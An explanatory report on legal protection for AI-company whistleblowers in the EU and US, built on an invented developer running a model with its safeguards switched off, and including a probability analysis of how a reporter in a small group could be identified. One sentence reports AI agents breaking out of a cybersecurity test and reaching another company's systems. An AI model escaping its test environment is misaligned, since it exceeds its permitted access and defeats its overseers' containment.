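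Employees of a company below the threshold do not get the procedure that comes with an internal channel. A company that must provide a channel has to acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months. These duties give the reporter a dated record and stop the company from ignoring the report indefinitely. In a company of 40, however, it would be hard to find anyone to receive reports who did not answer to the chief executive.

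The rest of the directive does not depend on headcount. The ban on retaliation still applies, the same kinds of people are protected, and anyone may report to a public authority or rely on Article 15. But Article 6 protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the channels that Article 8 requires. A small company without such a channel could argue, on this technical ground, that telling a manager does not count. The employee could reasonably reply that the directive defines internal reporting more broadly, as communicating information about a breach within the company, or could avoid the argument by reporting to an authority instead.

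The size threshold in Article 8 does not apply to companies covered by certain EU laws on financial services, money laundering, transport safety, and offshore oil and gas. Few AI developers are in these industries, but the list includes laws on market abuse and on what listed companies must disclose. A small developer whose shares traded on an EU exchange might therefore need an internal reporting channel.

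Member states may also require channels at smaller companies after assessing the risk of their activities, especially to the environment and public health. Ireland could do this for AI developers, but would have to tell the Commission why. Public bodies and the companies they own or control need a channel whatever their size, unless the member state exempts those with fewer than 50 workers.

Even a large developer is only required to open its internal channel to its own workers. It can choose whether to let contractors, shareholders and former staff use it. The contractor's engineer and the outside evaluator might therefore have no internal channel to use at a company with 5,000 employees.

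### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel. According to the Commission, the channel is for people with a professional connection to those developers or to providers of certain AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them.

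Reporters can submit an account in any official EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, and reporters can answer them there, still anonymously. This is especially useful for technical reports, since officials may need to ask which model is running, where it is running, and which safeguards are off.

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the person who made it within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. This is slow for a concern about a model already running, although nothing prevents the Office from acting sooner.

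According to AIWI, three AI Office staff receive all the reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. These are the Office's own commitments. AIWI, which gave some advice on drafting the Office's policies, says it cannot verify how the commitments work in practice.

The tool accepts some reports that the directive does not cover. AIWI quotes a passage in which the AI Office invites information about possible breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who reported something alarming but lawful could therefore have no claim under the directive if their employer found out.

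People with no professional connection to a developer can use a separate complaints tool. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that these complaints are not anonymous and must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. An insider who used the complaints tool by mistake would therefore give up anonymity.

Reporting to the AI Office doesn't appear to weaken a person's legal position, because Article 6 of the directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, whose guide predates the tool, expected reporting to national authorities to give the strongest protection. The one doubt is about going public later, because Article 15 ties its deadlines to national authorities' channels. Someone who may want to go public should also send the report to a national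 authority, so they can show they waited for an answer.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

Until August 2026 the AI Office could read a report and talk to the company, but it could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini lists the powers it has now:

- to request information and documents
- to obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- to require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk
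- in serious cases, to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market
- to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The first two powers are the most useful when combined with an insider's report. A report that names the model and the missing safeguards lets the regulator request the right documents, which it couldn't do if it knew nothing about the secret project. If the company then refuses access or gives inaccurate information, it risks a fine for that alone.

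The fines are much larger than California's. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the invented case, the AI Office's power to require a correction matters more than the fines, because the office could make the developer switch its safeguards back on.

The AI Office may be slow to use these powers. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first step, and turns to formal action if they do not resolve its concerns. This may suit an honest disagreement about what the law requires, but it is less suited to a deliberate breach, since a conversation could alert the company that someone has reported it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the July amendment also expanded the Office's enforcement powers, but this is little evidence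 of how readily the Office will use them.

### A model that never leaves the company

The AI Act applies mainly to what companies offer in Europe. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an online copy of the provision, defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the EU market. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a customer or for the company's "own use in the Union".

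A model that the invented developer runs only in California, for its own research, fits neither definition well. The developer has not made it available in Europe. If staff in the Dublin office used it, the developer might have put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. But "put into service" applies to systems, and the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch conclude that it is unclear whether people who report risks arising solely from internal use would be protected.

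SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly covers internal use. In Europe, the employee would have to connect the missing safeguards to a duty in the AI Act. Proving that the company broke its own published promise would probably not be enough.

If the developer already sold the same model in Europe and had switched the safeguards off only for its internal copy, the AI Office would have a much better argument that the developer's duties applied. If the developer planned to release the model there soon with the safeguards still off, the employee could report a breach that was very likely to happen.

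Uncertainty about whether the AI Act covers an internal model is a bigger problem for the AI Office than for the employee. The employee keeps the directive's protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the Act covered the model, even if a court later decides that it did not. While specialists regard the question as open, that belief is hard to call unreasonable. But the AI Office can't use its powers over a model that the Act doesn't cover. An order to withdraw a model from the market would also achieve nothing if the model had never been on the market.

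### National security and national differences

A developer's work for the military may put its model outside the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces the passage of the Act's preamble that excludes AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or a private body. The exclusion applies only "insofar as" the system serves those purposes, so one defence contract should not exempt the company's other work. The directive also leaves member states responsible for their own security and does not override their rules on classified information. An employee who reported a classified project could therefore be outside both laws.

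For everyone else, the quality of protection depends on the country. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to implement the directive, according to Koivula and Koch. But the Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in what people may report and how they are protected from retaliation. The directive also lets each state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Koivula and Koch warned that states might be slow to add the AI Act to their national laws, which could leave an employee with a right under EU law that their country's statute did not yet include.

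### The employee in Dublin and the safety lead in California

The employee in Dublin has better protection than most of the eight. They can report directly to the AI Office, and the company may not retaliate even if they were reasonably mistaken about whether the AI Act covers the model. If the company dismissed them afterwards, it would have to prove that it had a good reason. No employment contract can waive these rights.

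They should also report in Ireland. The Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports by form, email or telephone, and people can ask it beforehand whether a disclosure would qualify for protection. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, Ireland had not yet designated a specialist authority to receive reports about AI. The Commissioner's office might therefore have to forward the report to a body that could act, but the employee would have a record of telling a national authority.

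The safety lead in California can also use the AI Office's tool, but gains no protection from retaliation. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* reaches the same conclusion about all AI workers in the United States. AIWI says that protection depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract. Koivula and Koch say the same, but add that people based in the EU are protected even under a foreign contract. The directive's text contains no such test, so a court might interpret its scope differently. An American who works in California for a Californian company under a Californian contract would not be protected under any of these interpretations.

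The safety lead also cannot count on California law to protect a report to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient, and a court would have to decide whether a foreign body counts as a government agency under section 1102.5. The report would also have to concern a violation of American law, so the safety lead would need to describe how the company violated its framework as well as any breach of the AI Act.

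The safety lead should therefore send the same facts to California's Attorney General, first or on the same day. The developer might still claim that it dismissed the safety lead for giving confidential documents to a foreign regulator, and the outcome of the dispute would then depend on which report led to the dismissal.

A safety lead might accept that risk because the AI Office can inspect the model and order changes, which the Attorney General cannot do under SB 53. AIWI adds that if the developer misled its shareholders, the safety lead may also qualify for protection in the US under the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. That requires a separate procedure, which AIWI advises people to discuss with a lawyer before they report to the AI Office.

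## Checking what US federal law offers and what pending bills would add

No federal statute specifically protects private-sector workers who warn about AI. Congress has written separate whistleblower laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, so an insider at an AI company has federal protection only if the facts involve one of them. Sayidali and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

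The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the Senate since May 2025, would protect many such warnings. Until Congress passes it, an insider's best chance of protection under federal law is to show that the company's conduct was also fraud.

### When a safety concern is also a fraud

A company commits securities fraud when it knowingly or recklessly deceives investors about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. Endangering the public is not by itself securities fraud. But suppose the invented developer, while raising money, told investors that it runs its most capable model only with the safeguards in its framework. All eight people know this is false, and any of them could report it as possible fraud.

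The statement has to be specific, because courts usually treat a general claim, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as too vague to mislead anyone. The developer could also argue that investors care about its products, not about a model it uses internally. An employee could reply that investors would want to know about conduct that might lead to penalties and lost customers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has settled charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing". However, AI washing means exaggerating how a company uses AI, which is quite different from concealing a danger.

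Two laws protect people who report securities fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers employees of those companies' contractors. The law protects people who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It generally does not help staff of privately owned developers, though some may go public. Anthropic, for example, has published a prospectus for a stock-market listing. Dodd-Frank also applies to private companies, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. They can go straight to federal court and recover double back pay.

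The Supreme Court settled that last point in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior management that he suspected breaches of securities law, and claimed that the company dismissed him for it. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Someone who has reported to the SEC is also protected if the employer retaliates over an internal report of the same misconduct.

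At the invented developer, the safety lead's right to sue could therefore depend on which report they make first. If the company is private and fires them after they complain to the chief executive but before they write to the SEC, they have no claim under either act. If they had written to the SEC first, they could sue under Dodd-Frank.

The False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the federal government, protects contractors and agents as well as employees. It would apply if the developer sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had met the contract's safety requirements. If the contract covered only the copy the agency used, the developer might not breach it by switching off the safeguards on its internal copy.

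Fraud law also prohibits misleading investors about the danger but doesn't require the developer to remove it. The developer could tell investors that the safeguards were off and then leave them off.

### What S. 1792 would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a pending U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties.

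An AI security vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The head of security could report that the company guarded a model's weights poorly without showing that anyone had tried to take them. Because the definition refers to acquisition by a "person", it seems to leave out a model that copies itself out of the company's control, unless someone then obtains the copy.

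An AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind counts even if the developer broke no law and no harm occurred.

The bill's text requires a failure to respond to a danger, which is narrower than Sayidali and colleagues' description of it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. An engineer who discovers a hazard and tells a manager the same day may not be covered, because nobody has yet had a chance to deal with it. A court might well protect the engineer anyway, because otherwise employees would have to wait until management had ignored a problem before they could safely report it. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself. The invented case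 does not raise this difficulty, because the developer chose to switch the safeguards off.

For decades, federal law has protected federal employees who disclose substantial and specific dangers, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered the harm's likelihood, timing and seriousness. The safety lead would have a good argument on seriousness, and also on timing because the model is already running. The company would probably dispute the likelihood. The safety lead would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and would not have to predict the 50 deaths or billion dollars of damage that SB 53 requires.

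The invented developer's clearest offence, breaking its own published framework, would not count as a breach of federal law under S. 1792, because the duty to follow the framework comes from California. The eight would have to base their claim to protection on the danger instead. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a joint proposal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and CARMA, a research group on AI risk, would add breaches of state AI laws to the violations the bill covers. It warns that regulation in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois is moving ahead of federal law.

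AIWI and CARMA also propose protecting people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. S. 1792 as introduced protects reporting and taking part in investigations, but not refusal. Under the bill, a research lead told by the chief executive to switch off the safeguards could safely report the order to the government but might be fired for disobeying it. When only a few people can carry out such an order, protecting refusal could prevent the danger, whereas a report might come too late.

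S. 1792 applies to almost any business that pays someone for work, with no threshold for headcount, revenue or computing power. A developer with eight employees and no sales would therefore have the same obligations as Google.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

The original bill covers contractors. Section 2(6) defines a "covered individual" to include employees and independent contractors, whether current or former. Legal 500 reports this correctly, but Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with extending protection to contractors, which implies that the original left them out.

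That does not fully protect the contractor's engineer. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work, and the developer pays the contractor, which pays the engineer. The bill would therefore bar the contractor from punishing the engineer for a protected report, but the developer could probably still have the engineer removed from the project.

The engineer would also have to be careful about whom to tell. The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor at the whistleblower's own employer, or to someone else working for that employer who can investigate or act. If the engineer told one of the developer's managers instead, the contracting firm could argue that the report was not protected. A report to a government agency would avoid this problem.

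The outside evaluator's protection depends on how they are paid. A self-employed evaluator whom the developer pays directly is an independent contractor and has full protection. One who works for an evaluation company is in the same position as the engineer. An evaluator who takes no money from the developer, perhaps to stay independent, would have no protection against the developer. The bill says a covered individual "includes" employees and contractors, so a court could extend the term to other people, but the definition of an employer would still require payment.

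AIWI and CARMA would instead protect everyone the company has given access. This would work much better at a developer with few witnesses, because the people who can see a secret project may have little in common except their access to it.

### Where a report could go and what an employee could recover

Under S. 1792, an insider could report inside the company, to the US Attorney General, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not say that the agency must be federal, so a report to California's Attorney General should qualify. It explicitly covers reports to members of Congress, which LawAI doubted that SB 53 protects. Like SB 53, the bill does not list journalists or the public as recipients.

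An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure and burdens of proof that Congress wrote for airline workers. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

Under S. 1792, an employee must complain to the Department of Labor before suing. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so the airline law's 90-day limit would seem to apply. The time limit for the lawsuit is six years, or three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts, and never more than ten years from the retaliation. Legal 500 says the bill allows six years to bring a claim, but an employee who relied on this could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the case.

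An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or the court could add other remedies. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares, which can be a large part of what an AI researcher loses. It would make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable, and it includes no reward for reporting.

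S. 1792 would not require a developer to set up an internal channel, and would give no agency new powers over its models.

### The defence-bill amendment and the House drafts

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as Senate Amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass. They praised the amendment for covering contractors and for its remedies, although the original bill has both. Negotiators from both chambers decide the final text and can drop the amendment.

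Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious proposal the same month, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblower retaliation into national standards. Large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risk and follow them, or face penalties and injunctions. If the hypothetical developer broke its plan, it would violate federal law, and a court could order it to switch its safeguards back on.

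How many of the eight the draft Great American AI Act would protect depends on which law its whistleblower part follows. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists definitions of "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", all terms that SB 53 uses. If the whistleblower part also followed SB 53, only staff with certain safety duties would be protected for warning of a danger that breaks no law. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says the draft takes its whistleblower protections, among other provisions, from existing bipartisan bills, which would suggest the broader approach of S. 1792. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* refers only to protections for employees. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal, and call the draft a substantial step forward only "to an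 extent".

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Saxena's account of its requirements covers public information, risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews, but does not mention whistleblowers.

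*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that by November Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The summary mentions no whistleblower protection in the revision either, but the revised bill would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would give the government some information about the most automated work even if no insider spoke up. The auditors would be new witnesses and would need protection themselves.

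### The September attempt and the position in December

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still pending more than a year after Grassley introduced it.

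In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reports the attempt but doesn't say whether anyone objected. It evidently failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking each other's requests in their last week before the election campaign, including one for a bill on children's safety online, so the failure is weak evidence that senators oppose protecting AI whistleblowers.

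As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not settled the text of the defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe a push to include restrictions on selling AI chips to China, but do not mention the whistleblower amendment. If the final text leaves the amendment out, Congress is unlikely to have time to pass S. 1792 separately. If S. 1792 has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Grassley would have to reintroduce it.

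He would do so in a Senate that his party no longer controls. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the committee that handles the bill. Sanders says Congress is far behind in protecting people from AI. The change of control won't necessarily hurt the bill, since it has Democratic sponsors, but senators now planning comprehensive AI legislation may prefer to include whistleblower protection in a larger package. That package could take longer to pass and might override state law.

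### Whether Congress could override SB 53

In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that kept them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. SB 53 therefore remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

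The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. It would have covered what a developer does before deployment, which is when the invented developer switched off its safeguards. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper notes that it would have left in place state laws of "general applicability", meaning laws that apply to businesses generally.

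This would affect California's two whistleblower rules differently. Section 1102.5, which protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law, should remain in force. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier developers, so that exception would not cover it. Defenders of the protection would have to argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not how a company builds models. That argument is reasonable, but a court might not separate the ban from the rest of SB 53.

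Even if section 1102.5 survived, it might protect fewer reports. If Congress overrode SB 53's duty to follow a published framework without replacing it, an employee who reported that the safeguards were off would no longer be reporting a violation. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes, so it would still protect the report if Congress created the same duty in federal law.

The same test applies to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. According to Wiblin, who opposes it, the draft would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations. He says it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. He does not mention whistleblower protections. But if the draft removed California's duty to publish and follow a framework without creating an equivalent federal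 duty, it would take away most of what section 1102.5 offers the eight, even if it changed no employment law.

The draft would also make the government depend heavily on insiders. To get a 45-day order halting a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade one federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent, explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. At a developer where eight people can see the relevant work, the government could hardly make that case without help from at least one of them.

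Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft, and chief executive Dario Amodei conceded the company could have handled it better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms. Wiblin objects that states still could not halt a dangerous model themselves.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only less strict state laws. SB 53's whistleblower rules would stay in force unless the federal bill contained stronger ones.

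### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of a single federal rule want to replace the state laws that American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls a growing patchwork. They argue that consistent standards would help companies innovate, and the Trump administration adds that the patchwork weakens the United States in its competition with China. A national rule would also end arbitrary differences in how states protect whistleblowers. For example, New York covers contractors, but California does not.

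Opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker ones, or with none. Wiblin also worries that a federal government that already commands the military and the intelligence services would have sole authority over AI companies, and that no state could step in if it failed to act. An insider has a similar reason to want several authorities to report to. If the only one were close to the company, or hostile to it for political reasons, reporting might achieve nothing or might help someone misuse the information.

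The argument for consistency across states is much weaker for whistleblower protection than for technical standards. A developer might have to prepare different documents or tests for different states, but it can comply with every state's ban on retaliation by not retaliating. S. 1792 has no clause overriding state law, so it would give employees in every state a minimum level of protection and let California and New York keep or strengthen their own protections. Congress can do this without deciding who should regulate AI models.

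### Applying federal law to the eight

The middle column covers the case where the developer is privately owned and lied to its investors about the safeguards, and the person has reported this to the SEC.

| Person | Existing federal law | S. 1792, for a warning of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Protected, but probably responsible for the lie | Protected |
| Two research leads | Protected | Protected |
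| Head of security | Protected | Protected |
| Safety lead | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor's engineer | Possibly, against the contracting firm | Protected against the contracting firm, probably not against the developer |
| Employee in Dublin | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Possibly, against their own employer | Protected against the developer only if it pays them directly |

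The research leads would gain the most from S. 1792 because, unlike SB 53, it would protect their warnings whatever their duties.

S. 1792 would probably not help the employee in Dublin. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and nothing in the bill does. Irish law would remain the employee's main protection.

While the bill is pending, the safety lead at a private developer should tell the SEC about any lie to investors, and California's Attorney General about the developer's breach of its framework, before raising either with the chief executive.

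## Judging whether a reporter can stay unidentified in a small group

The safety lead can write to the Attorney General or the SEC without telling the chief executive. The chief executive may still find out that somebody has reported, for example if a regulator asks for a document that only an insider would know about or the story reaches a newspaper. The company can then look for the source. Its chances of finding that person depend mainly on how many people could have made the report (the anonymity set) and how quickly ordinary evidence narrows that group.

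### How evidence narrows the group

Suppose the developer in the invented case hires a law firm to find the reporter. At first the firm knows only that eight people had access to the project, so each has a 1 in 8 chance of being the reporter. The reporter quoted a memo about the safeguards, and an access log shows that only the safety lead, a research lead and the outside evaluator opened it. If the log is complete, the firm can rule out the other five, and the chance for each of the remaining three rises to 1 in 3.

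The firm then notices that the safety lead reopened the memo an hour before the report arrived. This might be a coincidence, since reading such memos is part of the safety lead's job. The firm can weigh this evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The firm multiplies each person's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that person were the reporter, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the timing is four times as likely if the safety lead is the reporter as it is if either of the others is. The three started with equal probabilities, so their weights are now 4, 1 and 1. The safety lead's probability is now 4/6, or 67%, and the other two have 17% each.

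Now suppose 800 people had access and 300 of them opened the memo. The same timing evidence gives one person a weight of 4, but the other 299 each have a weight of 1. The probability that this person is the reporter is 4/303, or 1.3%.

| Evidence so far | 8 people with access | 800 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the project | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 1 in 800 (0.1%) |
| Opened the memo | 1 in 3 (33%) | 1 in 300 (0.3%) |
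| Timing four times likelier for one person | 4 in 6 (67%) | 4 in 303 (1.3%) |

If *n* people remain and the evidence is *k* times likelier if one of them is the reporter than if any other is, the probability that this person is the reporter is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). To be 67% sure of one person among 300, the firm would need evidence about 600 times likelier for that person than for anyone else, such as a photograph of them posting the letter. Among three people, the evidence needs to be only four times likelier, such as activity at a suspicious hour.

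The calculation is uncertain because the "four times" is a guess and an access log can miss people who read the memo on a colleague's screen. If each of the five who never opened it were still a tenth as likely to be the reporter as someone who did, the safety lead's probability would fall only slightly, to 62%.

A more important simplification is that all eight people are treated as equally likely to be the reporter before the evidence is considered. In practice, the chief executive would rule themselves out and suspect whoever had objected before. If the company already thought the safety lead was twice as likely to report as each of the other two, the same timing evidence would raise the probability that the safety lead was the reporter to 80%. People who raise concerns internally first, as companies usually want them to, therefore become easier to identify if they later report anonymously.

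Even at 67%, the company would be wrong one time in three. A chief executive who mainly wanted the reports to stop might not care and could remove all three people from the project, which no company could do with a group of 300.

### What a second report gives away

Suppose the safety lead's report contains a detail that four of the eight know, and a later report adds another detail that four of the eight know. If only two people know both details, and the law firm assumes that the same person sent both reports, it has two suspects left. Using the timing evidence, the firm would then put the probability that the safety lead sent them at 80%.

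If four people in a group of eight know one detail in a report and four know another, chance alone would produce an average of two people who know both. Each detail that half the group knows tends to halve the number of suspects, so three such details can single out one person among the eight. In a group of 800, it would take about ten, and two details would still leave about 200 suspects.

The firm may be wrong to assume that one person sent both reports. Two insiders who each knew one detail could have reported separately, and the people who knew both details might have reported nothing.

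A reporter can avoid much of this by leaving details out. All eight people know that the safeguards are off, so a report containing only that fact could have come from any of them. But an official may find it hard to check a report with so little detail, and will probably ask which safeguards are off, since when, and on whose orders. Each answer could narrow the group if it reached the company. A reporter in a company of 800 could answer several such questions and still be hard to identify, but one of the eight may have to choose between staying unidentified and giving the regulator enough to act on.

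### Hiding the sender but not the content

Encryption keeps others from reading a message in transit. An anonymous inbox, such as the one the EU's AI Office runs, lets officials correspond with a reporter without learning who the reporter is. Neither changes what the message contains, so a quotation from a memo that only three people opened would still point to those three. An attached file can reveal more, since it may record who downloaded it. If the company had given each reader a slightly different version of the memo, a single quoted sentence could identify the reporter.

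The recipient's discretion therefore matters more than the technology. AIWI, which advised the AI Office on its reporting policies, notes that the Office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards the directive sets for national authorities. AIWI calls this unprecedented for an EU-level body. But the Office cannot investigate without giving the company some clue. If it asked for records of a project the company had never disclosed, the chief executive would know that one of the few others who knew about it had talked.

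The choice of channel can also narrow the group of possible reporters before anyone reads the report. SB 53 does not clearly require large developers to open their anonymous internal channel to anyone but covered employees. LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to identify who made an internal report, especially if they keep other employees out of the channel.

In the invented case, only the safety lead is certain to be a covered employee, though the head of security probably is one too. If the company let only those two use the channel, each would start with a 1 in 2 chance of being the reporter, before anyone had checked a log, and the head of security would know at once that the report came from the safety lead. Opening the channel to everyone with access, including the contractor's engineer and the evaluator, would take almost no extra effort and would raise the number of possible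 reporters to eight.

### Tracing leaks with AI

Working out who had access to a piece of information used to take time, because someone had to search documents and messages by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a tool that automates much of this search. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool finds the files or channels that contain the published information, lists who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

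This automates the first step of the calculation above. The Decoder relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which relied on one unnamed person. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder suggests the tool may be based on an internal data-analysis agent whose design OpenAI's engineers have presented. Such an agent has ordinary uses, so a company might not need to build anything new to search for a source.

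The account concerns leaks to the press, where the company can read exactly what the source revealed. A confidential report to a regulator gives the company much less text to search for, but the same tool could search for details from the regulator's questions or from an internal report.

Searches may also extend to personal phones, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the dismissals of October 2026.

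Automating the company's other work would add to the evidence. An employee who asks an AI agent for a document, instead of asking a colleague in conversation, usually leaves a record of the request and its time. If agents did most of the work at a developer, the company could have a record of much of what eight people read and asked for.

### How Barclays' chief executive looked for a letter-writer

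A case at Barclays shows how such a search can unfold when the chief executive is one of the people accused. In June 2016 a director of the bank received an anonymous letter, signed "John Q. Public", from someone who claimed to be a long-term shareholder. The writer questioned how Barclays had recruited a newly hired executive and how its chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that executive at a previous employer. The *Final Notice* (2018), a decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, sets out what Staley did next.

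Staley believed the writer of the shareholder's letter was a former colleague outside Barclays, acting out of malice. Within days, another letter with similar allegations reached the bank's New York office from writers who said they were employees. Staley accepted that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect these writers, but thought it did not protect a shareholder. On 28 June he told the bank's security team to find out who had written the shareholder's letter.

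The next day, at a meeting that included the heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources, Staley was told that he should not try to identify either letter's author. He accepted this and the security team stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the authors in these circumstances. Staley took this to mean that the shareholder's letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told the team that he had clearance to resume.

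The team sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where someone had bought the postage and what it had cost. The team then tried to get video footage of the purchase, but on 3 August it told Staley that it could not and had not identified the author. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to the author, and there was none.

The bank's board learned of the search in early 2017, ordered an investigation and informed the regulators. In May 2018, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity. Each regulator set a penalty of 10% of his relevant annual income of about £4.6 million, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. The two fines totalled £642,430.

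The FCA and PRA also required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing, including any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. Senior managers had to vouch personally for the bank's systems. The requirements lasted until the end of 2020.

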